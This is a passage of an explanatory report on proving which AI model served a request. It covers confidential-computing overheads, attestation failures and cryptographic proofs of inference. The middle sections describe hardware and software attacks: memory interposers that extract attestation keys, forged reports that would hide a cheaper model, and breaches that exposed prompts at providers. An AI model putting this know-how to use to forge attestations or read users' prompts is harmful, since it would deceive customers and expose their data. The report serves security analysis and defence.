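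In September 2026 OPAQUE, another company in this business, released a proposed open standard for such arrangements, the Weight Custody Manifest. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes how it works. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements, and both the developer and the company that keeps the key sign it. A serving machine asks the broker for a single-use challenge, which serves as the nonce, and returns a report containing the challenge and a temporary encryption key. The broker then encrypts the model's key so that only that machine can decrypt it. Anyone who copied the report and sent it from another machine would be unable to decrypt the key they received.

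The permission also expires, so the machine must renew it at set intervals or stop serving and erase the key. This lets a developer withdraw a model from a host, provided the machine's software obeys the rule.

When Siddique ran the public example, the broker released the key to a machine with the approved measurement and refused it to one with a changed measurement. But the example runs on an ordinary computer with synthetic attestation reports and a placeholder key, so it tests only the broker's decision logic. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the standard's 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on a real H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, which would be better evidence, but the public tests don't reproduce it.

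A valid report also doesn't make the approved software safe. Siddique points out that if the program can export the weights, an attested copy can too.

Key release helps the developer more than the API customer, because a host can cheat by answering with a cheaper model and never asking the broker for the key. The customer still has to check the attestation of the machine that sends the reply.

### What it costs

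The GPU does arithmetic at normal speed in confidential mode. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data that passes between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs. Providers care most about throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second across all its customers.

Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA H100. With one request at a time, the TEE reduced throughput by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, throughput fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943. The wait for the first token rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds with one request and from 68 to 79 with 64.

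Two other studies also found that the loss shrinks as the server handles more text at once. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured losses of 4% to 8% on the H100, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reproduced the trend on the newer H200.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report less encouraging results in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. At a fixed request rate, confidential mode reduced throughput by 15% for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model and by 17.5% for a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by confidential throughput instead of normal throughput.) The Qwen model also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in normal mode.

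The Qwen model may have lost more because of its architecture rather than its size. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so its steps are short and a fixed delay takes up more of each one. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits what Asad and Grunseid found on the B200, a GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

Asad and Grunseid found that every instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Standard vLLM sent about 185 instructions per generation step, which added about 2.2 milliseconds. With 8 requests at once, a normal step took 4.5 milliseconds and a confidential one took 6.8, so throughput fell by a third. A larger batch makes each step longer without adding instructions, so they project a loss of about 15% at the batch sizes providers commonly use. Recording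 a whole step in advance and sending it as a single instruction nearly removed the delay in a synthetic test.

SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the copy made the GPU wait, and bigger batches didn't help. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a background process. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights then lost a median of 1.2% across ten combinations of prompt and reply length, and 6.5% in the worst case.

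Running a model too large for one GPU also involves encrypted traffic between GPUs. Software changes can reduce this traffic but not remove it. In the table below, the H100 figures come from Cai and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues, and the B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid. All losses are relative to normal throughput.

| Model | GPUs | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
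| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 1 H100 | 1 | 15.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 1 H100 | 64 | 2.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1 H100 | 100 | 14.3% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 1 H100 | 32 | 13.4% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 1 H100 | 50 | 16.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, standard SGLang | 1 B200 | 16 | 34.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, standard SGLang | 1 B200 | 64 | 38.9% |
| Nemotron 3, 120 billion | 1 B200 | 16 | 2.8% |
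| Nemotron 3, 120 billion | 1 B200 | 64 | 1.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7, 229 billion, modified SGLang | 8 B200 | 8 | none measurable |
| MiniMax M2.7, 229 billion, modified SGLang | 8 B200 | 128 | 5.4% |

The throughput loss also depends on the length of the reply. With 32 simultaneous requests and 1,024-token prompts, the MiniMax model lost 14.4% of its throughput on 256-token replies and 1.1% on 2,048-token replies, though the loss on the longer replies was nearer 3% in repeated runs. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and a longer reply spreads that overhead over more tokens.

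The law firm's request, a long contract with a short answer, is a kind with high overhead. In a test with 32,000-token prompts and 256-token replies, the MiniMax model lost 14.5% on a set-up that split the reading of each prompt between two GPUs. A Qwen model with 397 billion weights lost only 1.9% on a set-up that didn't split this work.

A provider that loses 3% of its throughput needs about 3% more hardware to serve the same customers, while one that loses 38.9% needs 64% more. Asad and Grunseid think well-configured servers can expect to lose 1% to 3%, but they work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential serving. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, and NVIDIA has an interest too. The larger losses come from the same B200 experiments, and the software changes that avoid them were not yet standard in the main engines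 in mid-2026. A provider that switches on confidential mode without those changes should probably plan for a loss well above 3%.

Some other overheads are small. The B200 reserves 700 megabytes of its roughly 183 gigabytes of memory and draws no extra power. Loading weights from the processor onto the GPU is about 15 times slower, but this happens only when the server starts. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, a 140-gigabyte model takes about 40 seconds to load instead of 3.

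None of these experiments covers a service that spreads one request over several machines. Large services often read the prompt on one machine and write the reply on another, so they must move a lot of data between GPUs quickly. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the direct route between machines, which forces the data through the CPUs, a slower route. Both Tinfoil (2026) and Asad and Grunseid expect some of the overhead to disappear once systems support TDISP, a standard that lets a device such as a GPU work directly with a protected machine's memory.

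### Which accelerators support it

NVIDIA introduced confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, the H100 and H200, and kept it in the Blackwell generation. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Rubin generation has a third version. The GPU needs a host processor with its own TEE. Google Cloud, for example, pairs H100s with Intel processors and Blackwell GPUs with AMD ones.

Sources disagree about whether hardware attestation covers TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and uses to run its Gemini models. Song writes that it does not cover TPUs or Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief on the system that handles private requests from Google's AI features, describes a "hardened TPU platform" that runs only attested software. Google introduced this platform with Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU.

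The brief shows that Google attests its TPU servers only to its own systems. When a phone sends a request, it connects to a front-end server inside an AMD TEE and checks that server, which then passes the request to the TPU servers. Google's systems check the TPU servers against internal reference values and give them credentials to join the network only if they pass. The phone never receives evidence from a TPU, so its trust in the servers behind the front end depends on its trust in the front end.

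Song is therefore right about what a customer can verify, although TPUs do have some attestation. Google designs the chip, runs the servers and decides which software passes, so the attestation gives no protection against Google. With an NVIDIA GPU in an Intel server, NVIDIA and Intel certify the hardware, and a different company usually operates it. Google also publishes hashes of the programs that its servers run, but these don't identify the model's weights.

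Outsiders have examined the TPU platform once, when the security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the system's design. That review did not cover the AMD platform. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

Google announced the TPU 8tx, a TPU for confidential inference, on 9 November 2026, but Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed it as "coming soon" that month. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* calls it Google's first confidential TPU and reports that it pairs Google's AI chips with AMD host processors. Apple's private AI service, which expanded to Google Cloud in June 2026, uses Intel processors and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs there, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

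## When does hardware attestation fail?

A customer can rely on an attestation only if the chip's signing key is still secret, the software in the protected machine behaves as its source code suggests, and somebody checks the report. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly. Since 2025, researchers and attackers have found failures in most parts of it. Some let outsiders read prompts, others would let a provider misstate which model answered, and many allow both.

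### The chip and its signing key

In autumn 2025 three research projects attacked server TEEs through their memory. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and carries the traffic between them.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a board that at first behaves normally, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). This lets the attacker corrupt memory or restore old contents. KU Leuven puts the cost of the board at less than 50 euros. Intel and AMD responded to the same team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, with software fixes, but Battering RAM exploits the hardware's design. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only reads memory traffic. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the two projects' boards. Both attacks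 were limited to servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

The WireTap researchers then extended their work to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They built their equipment for under $1,000 from secondhand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

Hardware attestation can fail because server processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory traffic can tell when a value repeats. Chuang and colleagues exploited this to recover the secret key used for Intel's attestations from fully patched machines. Chip makers accepted this weaker encryption to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, and Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change it.

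Anyone with this key can sign a report with any contents. A dishonest provider could run a 4-bit copy of a model on an ordinary server and sign a report containing the official model's root hash and the provider's own encryption key. The law firm's checks would all pass. The provider could also read the contract, so the firm would lose both its privacy and its evidence about the model. The researchers did something close to this. They ran language model chat software without any protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation because they presented a GPU report from a different computer.

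On AMD processors, the team extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected machine but did not forge reports. A host that obtained a server's private key this way could impersonate the server after a genuine attestation, which again threatens both privacy and the claim about which model answered.

A provider might well find this attack worth the money. If it answers a million requests a day and saves $0.002 on each by running a cheaper model, it recovers $1,000 in half a day. It would still need the skill to carry out the attack and staff who keep quiet about it. If it used one stolen key for a whole fleet, every report would carry the same chip's certificate, and somebody collecting reports might notice.

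The chip makers don't consider these physical attacks defects they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that they are out of scope, and lists the 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms the new research covers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

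How much physical attacks matter depends on who owns the machine. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company mostly worries about other tenants, intruders and careless administrators, and can rely on the cloud company to guard the building. An API customer who wants proof that the provider is honest can't rely on the provider to guard servers it owns. TEE.fail requires physical access and control of the operating system, and such a provider has both. A provider that rents its servers would need the owner's help to carry out the same attack, so attestation is considerably stronger evidence when the provider rents from an unrelated company.

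The customer then needs to know where the machine is, and an ordinary attestation doesn't include that. Phala (2025), a company that runs models inside TEEs, acknowledged this in its response to TEE.fail but told its customers that they remained fully protected and needed to do nothing. It had taken the earlier WireTap attack more seriously, writing that trust collapses once someone extracts the attestation keys, and moving from Intel's older SGX technology to NVIDIA's confidential mode and TDX, which is vulnerable to TEE.fail.

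Chuang and colleagues report that several TEE projects, mostly blockchain ones, are adding proof of location or lists of individual processors known to be in secure buildings. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how hard it has been to prove location. Google Cloud's attestations for Intel's and AMD's protected machines carried no real endorsement from Google, so a customer could not use them to show that a machine was in a Google data center. A separate scheme, Proof of Cloud, relies on witnesses to vouch for a machine's location, so the customer has to trust the witnesses too.

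*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the seed from which each chip derives its attestation keys. The keys also depend on the firmware version, so whoever has the seed can probably sign reports as a chip with the latest security updates, as the paper's title suggests. The attack is worse than an interposer in one respect, because it needs no physical access and a provider could run it on a rented machine if the owner gave it enough control. The paper covers only Milan, an older generation, and a client can refuse reports from those chips.

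### The software inside, and whatever the measurement leaves out

None of the failures that attackers are known to have exploited involved circuit boards. One of them was at Phala. OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed in November, but Miller says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) also lists a preliminary incident report from Phala among providers' security announcements.

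Phala sells only TEE-based inference, but according to Miller, the server where a prompt was stolen was running in a developer bypass mode, which leaves the hardware protection unused. The attacker also had to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the protected machine. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that production traffic at Phala was passing through software left in such a mode.

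The planted secrets could reveal only theft, so there is no evidence either way about altered replies. Phala, or an intruder who controlled the server, could have changed the answers or swapped the model while the protection was off.

Phala's second serious incident of the year took place between 31 May and 1 June, when an attacker replaced the start-up scripts on other people's machines with one that copied out their secrets when the machines restarted. Phala (2026) explains that some of the functions that let customers edit their protected machines did not check who owned the machines. The hardware itself did not fail. Phala's model servers include this kind of script in the measurement, and if the affected machines did too, a customer comparing measurements would have seen a change, but only after the secrets had been copied. The affected machines were customers' own, but the same flaw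 on a machine serving a model would have endangered both the prompts and the model's identity.

An attacker got into NEAR AI's system even though the protection was on, using a control function in the SGLang engine that replaces a model's weights while the server is running. Miller explains that this function could run data it received as code, and that NEAR had never set the password that should protect it. A second flaw, in NEAR's own proxy, let an outside request through.

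NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. The intruder reached other systems from that server and downloaded account details of about 100 users. They also retrieved data, including chat history, from 18 AI agents running outside any TEE. NEAR found no sign that anyone had read stored private conversations. The report rightly concludes that confidential computing keeps out the operator and the host but does not protect against a flaw in the software running inside the TEE.

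NEAR describes the incident as a breach of privacy, but it also threatened the proof of which model answered, since an attacker who can run code inside the machine can load other weights or edit the output. The flawed version was the approved version, so the attestation would have looked the same before and during the attack. Tinfoil's Modelwrap would not help either, since it checks only weights read from disk.

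Attestation can also fail when something outside the measurement changes what the measured software does. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes such a flaw in the protected servers that Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp. The servers accepted some start-up settings that the measurement did not cover. A Meta insider could have used one of them to load malicious code while the attestation remained valid. The flaw threatened both guarantees, although the auditors' example was an insider logging messages. Meta now rejects dangerous settings. The auditors' rule is that a protected machine must measure everything it loads or treat it as hostile.

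The encryption between the customer and the machine can also have a gap. Venice, a reseller of private inference, offers end-to-end encryption in which the customer's software sends a key for encrypting the answer. That key travels outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. Miller credits a researcher who writes as KTibow with pointing out that an insider at Venice, or an intruder, could substitute their own key and read the answers. Unless the model's server also signs its replies, the same person could change an answer before passing it on.

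The thefts that Dragos found also show why it matters where the encryption ends. In the largest of the three breaches, some of the stolen secrets came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived, so a TEE around the model would have made no difference if the prompts were readable at that point.

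### Checks that nobody makes

An attestation gives no protection if the client doesn't check it, and parts of that check seem easy to leave out. Cure53 (2026), a security testing firm, examined ExpressVPN's AI service and found that the code did not verify the signatures on the attestations, a flaw it rated high-severity. Without a signature check, a dishonest host can forge an attestation without stealing a key from a chip. Trail of Bits found that in WhatsApp's system, the machines running language models did not verify the GPU's attestation.

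A correct signature check is of limited use if nobody can connect the measurement to source code. Trail of Bits rated another WhatsApp finding as high severity because outsiders could not rebuild the machine images and so could not confirm what the published hashes stood for. Google's cloud servers have a similar problem one layer down, in the firmware. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google builds the firmware with proprietary tools, and a request for a version that outsiders could reproduce was unsuccessful. Customers can then tell that the software has not changed, but they have to take the company's word for how it handles their data and which model it runs.

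Somebody also has to review the code for flaws. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encrypted service, a 2025 review of dstack, the open-source system they all build on. He knows of no private inference company that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in the software. Volunteers do most of the reviewing. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR software image since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September that only NEAR's proxy protected them. It missed that one function could run code and that the proxy had a security hole. Four volunteer reviews of Venice, including Miller's, missed the flaw that KTibow found.

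### How independent reviewers rate the services

Miller also keeps a public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, which collects attestations from several services every day and tests them automatically. The tests include checking whether the report contains a fresh nonce, whether the processor and GPU reports pass verification, whether the report is tied to the server's encryption key, and whether it commits to the software's configuration.

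Passing is necessary for a good rating but not enough. To reach Stage 1, a service also has to satisfy requirements that a program can't easily test. Outsiders must be able to connect the measurement to public code, the operator must make upgrades publicly visible, with notice where they matter, and there must be no back doors or debugging access. The ratings assume a strict client that refuses any software version nobody has reviewed. A service that misses a requirement stays at Stage 0. These verdicts rest on findings from May 2026, before the November incidents:

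| Service | Stage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, with a strict client | 1 | A public blockchain records each change to the approved software |
| Tinfoil | 1 | The settings that the operator controls cannot affect the handling of prompts |
| Phala's models, sold through RedPill | 0 | The machines ran developer images on which the operator could log in |
| Chutes' models, sold through RedPill | 0 | The evidence left out the GPU's report and the software configuration |
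| Venice | 0 to 1 for the servers, 0 for its instructions to AI agents | Some attestations were unreachable, and the instructions omitted the standard checks |

Phala's rating was a good warning. Operator login on a developer image may not be the same weakness as the bypass mode in November, but both come from running test software in production. NEAR's rating gave no warning because the criteria cover ways the operator could cheat, and the attacker used an ordinary bug. A strict client would have kept sending prompts to the compromised server, since the server was running exactly the software that reviewers had approved.

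The automated results are harder to interpret. Only one of the 22 listed models passed every required test. Several of the others failed because the connection timed out or the service no longer offered the model. Tinfoil, which received one of the two best verdicts, did not pass on any model. The registry also uses a checking program from Phala that reads Intel's and NVIDIA's signed statements without verifying their signatures, so some of the passes may be weaker evidence than they appear.

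The registry's most relevant finding for model identity is from 5 May, when a client asked NEAR AI for DeepSeek V3.1 and got Qwen3.5, a different model with 122 billion weights. The client detected the mismatch by comparing the attested model's name with the one it had requested. The reason may have been innocent, such as a redirect from a retired model, but a client that checked only for genuine hardware and approved software would have accepted the answer. NEAR's gateway also had no list of permitted software configurations at the time, so any protected Intel machine with up-to-date security could pass its check.

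### The defenders' reply

Miller has found fault with nearly all these services but still thinks the hardware is worth having. He argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack on Phala. He is probably right, since the stolen prompts came from a server where the protection was off. His argument also fits the rest of the Dragos findings, in which thieves took prompts carrying a "zero data retention" flag, the provider's promise not to store them. Unlike that flag, encryption that ends inside a protected machine offers some defense against intruders.

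The record of the TEE companies is not reassuring by comparison, though. Miller notes that they carry 0.5% or less of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day, yet one of the three providers it removed was apparently a TEE company. This shows that buying from a TEE company did not by itself protect customers, but three removals are too few to show that TEE companies are less secure than other providers.

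Most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter. A customer who sends a readable prompt to a gateway can't check the machine behind it, so the gateway has to. OpenRouter plans to run its own planted-secret tests, trace where requests go and demand assurances from providers before restoring their zero-retention status. Phala now advertises that a customer's software can verify the gateway before sending anything, and that every reply comes with a signed receipt. Phala says this check compares the gateway's software with approved versions when the customer has supplied a list of them. Other customers get a weaker check.

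The defenders also note that attestations, source code and configuration files stay in public logs, so reviewers can work out afterwards what a server was running on a given day. This is an advantage over an ordinary provider, whose customers have to rely on its own account of a breach. After the NEAR attack, Miller could point to the public configuration file that lacked a password, and to teemoon's dated notes about it. The logs are less useful for finding out what the intruder did, because code that runs after launch may leave no trace in the measurements. A customer who received an answer from that server on 8 November could confirm which software NEAR had approved, but not whether that software alone had produced the answer.

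## How does a cryptographic proof of inference work, and what does it cost?

With secure hardware, the customer depends on a chip maker's secret keys and on the software inside the machine. A cryptographic proof of inference removes both dependencies. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights. After answering a request, it can prove the reply by doing a second, much larger calculation, which produces a file showing that the committed weights gave that reply. The law firm could check the file on an ordinary computer, without a GPU or the weights, and anyone else could repeat the check years later. Cryptographers call the provider the prover and whoever checks the file the verifier.

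*Sable* writes the claim as an equation:

y = F(W, x, s).

Here x is the prompt, W the committed weights, s the seed for the random draws, and F the calculation that turns these into the reply, y. The firm knows x, s and y, but it has only a fingerprint of W and can't afford to run F.

### Committing to the weights

A Merkle tree lets a provider reveal one block of the weights and show that it belongs to the published root. A proof needs more than this because, as the random-path method showed, a forger who alters a single number among thousands will usually escape detection if the verifier checks only a few.

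Proof systems therefore often encode the data before hashing it. A Reed–Solomon code treats a list of N numbers as points on a polynomial curve and records the curve's height at 2N places. Two different curves of this kind meet at fewer than N places, so changing one number in the list changes more than half of the recorded heights. A verifier who compares 20 random places will miss the change less than once in a million times. A forger could also record heights that fit no such curve, so the proof includes a test of whether they are close to fitting one. *Sable* checks 153 random places in each proof.

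The provider commits to the weights once per model and to the trace of intermediate values for each reply. With an open-weight model, anyone can recompute *Sable*'s weight commitment from the downloaded files.

### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

A proof requires exact equations, but ordinary inference rounds differently depending on the order of the additions. Provers therefore use a version of the model that has only whole numbers, and they keep those numbers small by storing only the remainder after division by a fixed prime p. *Sable* uses p = 2,130,706,433, which fits in 32 bits, so a GPU can multiply the remainders quickly. Some older systems use primes of about 256 bits, so each multiplication takes many machine operations.

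Rounding needs some care. Suppose the model has to divide 1,000 by 256 and round to the nearest whole number. The provider supplies the answer, 4, together with a leftover of 104, and the proof checks that

1,000 + 128 = 256 × 4 + 104

and that the leftover is between 0 and 255. Without the second condition, the provider could claim that the answer was 3 and the leftover 360.

A cheat could also exploit the remainders, because an equation can appear to balance when its two sides differ by p, just as p + 5 and 5 have the same remainder. *Sable* prevents this by proving that every quantity stays well within range. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers is at most about 529 million, a quarter of p.

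This changes the model slightly, as opML's fixed-point numbers do. *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights scored 81.8% on a broad knowledge exam and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% and 88.6% for the 16-bit original. Its most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions in a test text, about three times as often as for a standard 8-bit copy. A provider that wants to prove its replies this way has to serve the whole-number version. With 32 requests at once, *Sable*'s server wrote text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit one.

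### Checking a matrix product without computing it

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and checking a product is much easier than computing it. Take two small matrices, with semicolons between the rows:

A = (2, 3; 1, 4) and B = (5, 1; 2, 6).

Their product is (16, 20; 13, 25). Suppose the provider instead claims C = (16, 20; 13, 26). The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (7, 3), and multiplies it through both sides:

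- Br = (5×7 + 1×3, 2×7 + 6×3) = (38, 32)
- A(Br) = (2×38 + 3×32, 1×38 + 4×32) = (172, 166)
- Cr = (16×7 + 20×3, 13×7 + 26×3) = (172, 169)

The second entries differ, so the claim is false. With the true product, Cr would also have been (172, 166).

For matrices this small, the check is no faster than the multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million. If the verifier draws each entry of r at random from the whole numbers below p, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for *Sable*'s prime.

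The provider must not know r before it commits to its answer. If it knew r would be (7, 3), it could claim a bottom row of (16, 18) instead of (13, 25). The errors cancel, because 16×7 + 18×3 is also 166.

### Sumcheck

The verifier in that example holds all three matrices, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. Many proof systems get around this with sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s. If the verifier also picks random multipliers for the rows of C, checking the whole product reduces to checking that 4,096 products add up to a certain number. Sumcheck lets the verifier test this without adding up the terms.

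In a small example of how the proof works, the provider commits to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17.

1. The provider sends the totals of the two halves, 8 and 9, and the verifier checks that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 4, and both sides use it to blend the halves into one, by the rule first + 4 × (second − first). The pairs (3, 5) and (2, 7) become (−1, 13), and the totals 8 and 9 become 12.
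3. The provider now has to show that the two remaining numbers add up to 12. It sends −1 and 13. The verifier checks the sum, picks another random number, say 2, and blends again to get −1 + 2 × 14 = 27.
4. The verifier asks for the same blend of the original four numbers, which the provider reveals with a proof that it fits the commitment. The answer is 27, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the provider had claimed 18. It would have had to send halves that add up to 18, such as 8 and 10, which blend to 16. It would then have had to send two numbers that add up to 16, such as −1 and 17, which blend to 35. The commitment gives 27, so the verifier rejects the claim. The provider could escape detection only if a random number made the true and false blends equal, which has a chance of about 1 in p per round.

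Each round halves the list, so 4,096 terms take 12 rounds. In each round, the verifier does only a few operations, while the prover has to go through all the remaining terms. The same procedure works for sums of products, with three numbers per round instead of two.

The last step of a sumcheck on a matrix product leaves two claims to check, one about the weights and one about the layer's input. The verifier checks the first against the commitment to the weights. The second becomes a claim about the previous layer's output. *Sable*'s prover repeats this for each layer, working backward from the reply to the prompt, which the verifier already has.

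### Looking up what equations express badly

A model also contains functions that are awkward to write as sums and products. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, and activation functions apply a fixed curve to each number. The prover handles these with a table that lists every permitted input with its correct output, and proves that every input-output pair the model used appears in the table.

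*Sable* does this with fractions. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the model looked up 4, 4 and 9. The provider commits to the number of times it used each entry, and the verifier picks a random Z and checks that

1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) = 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9).

The left side comes from the values the model used, and the right side comes from the table and the counts. If the model had used 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no table entry would match it. To look up input-output pairs, the prover first combines each pair into one number with a random multiplier.

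The counts are also remainders after division by p, so a wrong value that the model used exactly p times would have a count of zero and go undetected. This could happen in a *Sable* proof covering 4,096 tokens, which makes 108 billion lookups, about 50 times p. *Sable* therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion, each with its own counts.

### Replacing the verifier's choices with a hash

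So far the verifier has had to send random numbers while the provider waits. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir described how to avoid this by having the provider hash everything it has committed to so far and use the result as the random number. In the matrix example, changing the bottom row to (16, 18) would change the hash, so r would no longer be (7, 3) and the errors would no longer cancel. The provider can then send the whole proof as one file, and the verifier recomputes the hashes to check that the provider followed the rule.

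A provider working alone can keep trying forgeries until it gets a lucky hash, so a one-in-two-billion chance of success per attempt is far too high. *Sable* draws its random numbers from a much larger set and puts the chance of a false proof at about one in 2¹⁰³ per attempt. A provider that tried a trillion forgeries a second would take about 300 billion years, on average, to succeed.

Each proof like *Sable*'s also reveals a little about the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by mixing random numbers into the data before the provider commits to it, so the revealed values carry no information about the model. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. zkLLM and FlashProve hide the weights this way.

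### Why proving is so much slower than answering

Every one of these steps is cheap for the verifier and laborious for the prover. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list four reasons:

- AI chips are fastest at low-precision matrix arithmetic, whereas proofs need exact remainders, which run on a GPU's slower integer units.
- The prover must account for every intermediate value, and these far outnumber the weights.
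- It has to encode and hash all of that data, or process it in some similarly expensive way.
- The data often doesn't fit on the GPU, so the prover spends time moving it in and out.

*Sable*'s proof of 4,096 tokens involves about 117 billion committed numbers, of which 34 billion are weights. The work grows faster than the length of the text because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Proving a single text of 16,384 tokens takes 397.5 seconds, while proving four texts of 4,096 tokens in one proof takes 253.1 seconds.

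### From zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024 zkLLM proved a pass through a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, much larger than the networks earlier systems had handled. DeepProve, from 2026, works with much smaller models but proves a whole generated sequence, so the prover doesn't have to start again for each new token. The table combines figures from Xia and colleagues and *Sable*.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | What one proof covers |
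|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 1 A100 GPU | 0.39 seconds | One pass over 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 0.3 seconds | A whole generated sequence |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 0.7 seconds | A whole generated sequence |
| *Sable* (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 1 RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 seconds | 4,096 tokens, including the whole reply |
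| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1 H100 GPU | 0.009 seconds | 1,024 tokens, with one output token checked by default |

The times are not directly comparable because the systems run on different hardware and prove different things. zkLLM's proofs are much smaller, at under 200 kilobytes, because it commits with elliptic curves instead of hashes. *Sable* calculates that zkLLM needed 30.2 picoseconds per weight and token and FlashProve needed 0.56, counting only the weights that a token uses. That is a 54-fold improvement in about two years, partly due to a newer GPU.

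The gain is larger for Llama 4 Maverick. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, or 51 seconds per token, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

### How FlashProve gets its speed

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026, with collaborators from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It proves inference for a publicly available 4-bit version of Maverick, converted to whole-number arithmetic with tables for the functions that need them. In *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Razzaq (2026) identifies three choices that make it fast.

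First, Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights, or 4%, for each token. FlashProve's proving work grows with the number of weights used, although the commitment covers all 400 billion.

The prover also works after the reply is finished. It can process the whole text in one pass, as a server does when it reads a prompt, and it can handle many requests together. It processes 17 tokens per second when it handles one request at a time and 111 in batches of 24. Batches of 64 raised this to 123 but were unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. A batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes, so the customer would receive the proof well after the reply.

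The weights stay in the host computer's memory and stream through the GPU in sections, so one 80-gigabyte GPU is enough. The host needs about 290 gigabytes of memory.

Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes. *Sable* reports that one FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The limit comes from the zero-knowledge part. Presumably each batch reveals a few more positions in the encoded weights, and the random padding can hide only a limited number. After that, the provider can commit again, but fresh padding would change the published value, so a customer would probably need another proof linking the old value to the new one to know that the weights were still the same. Song proposes a commitment without this limit.

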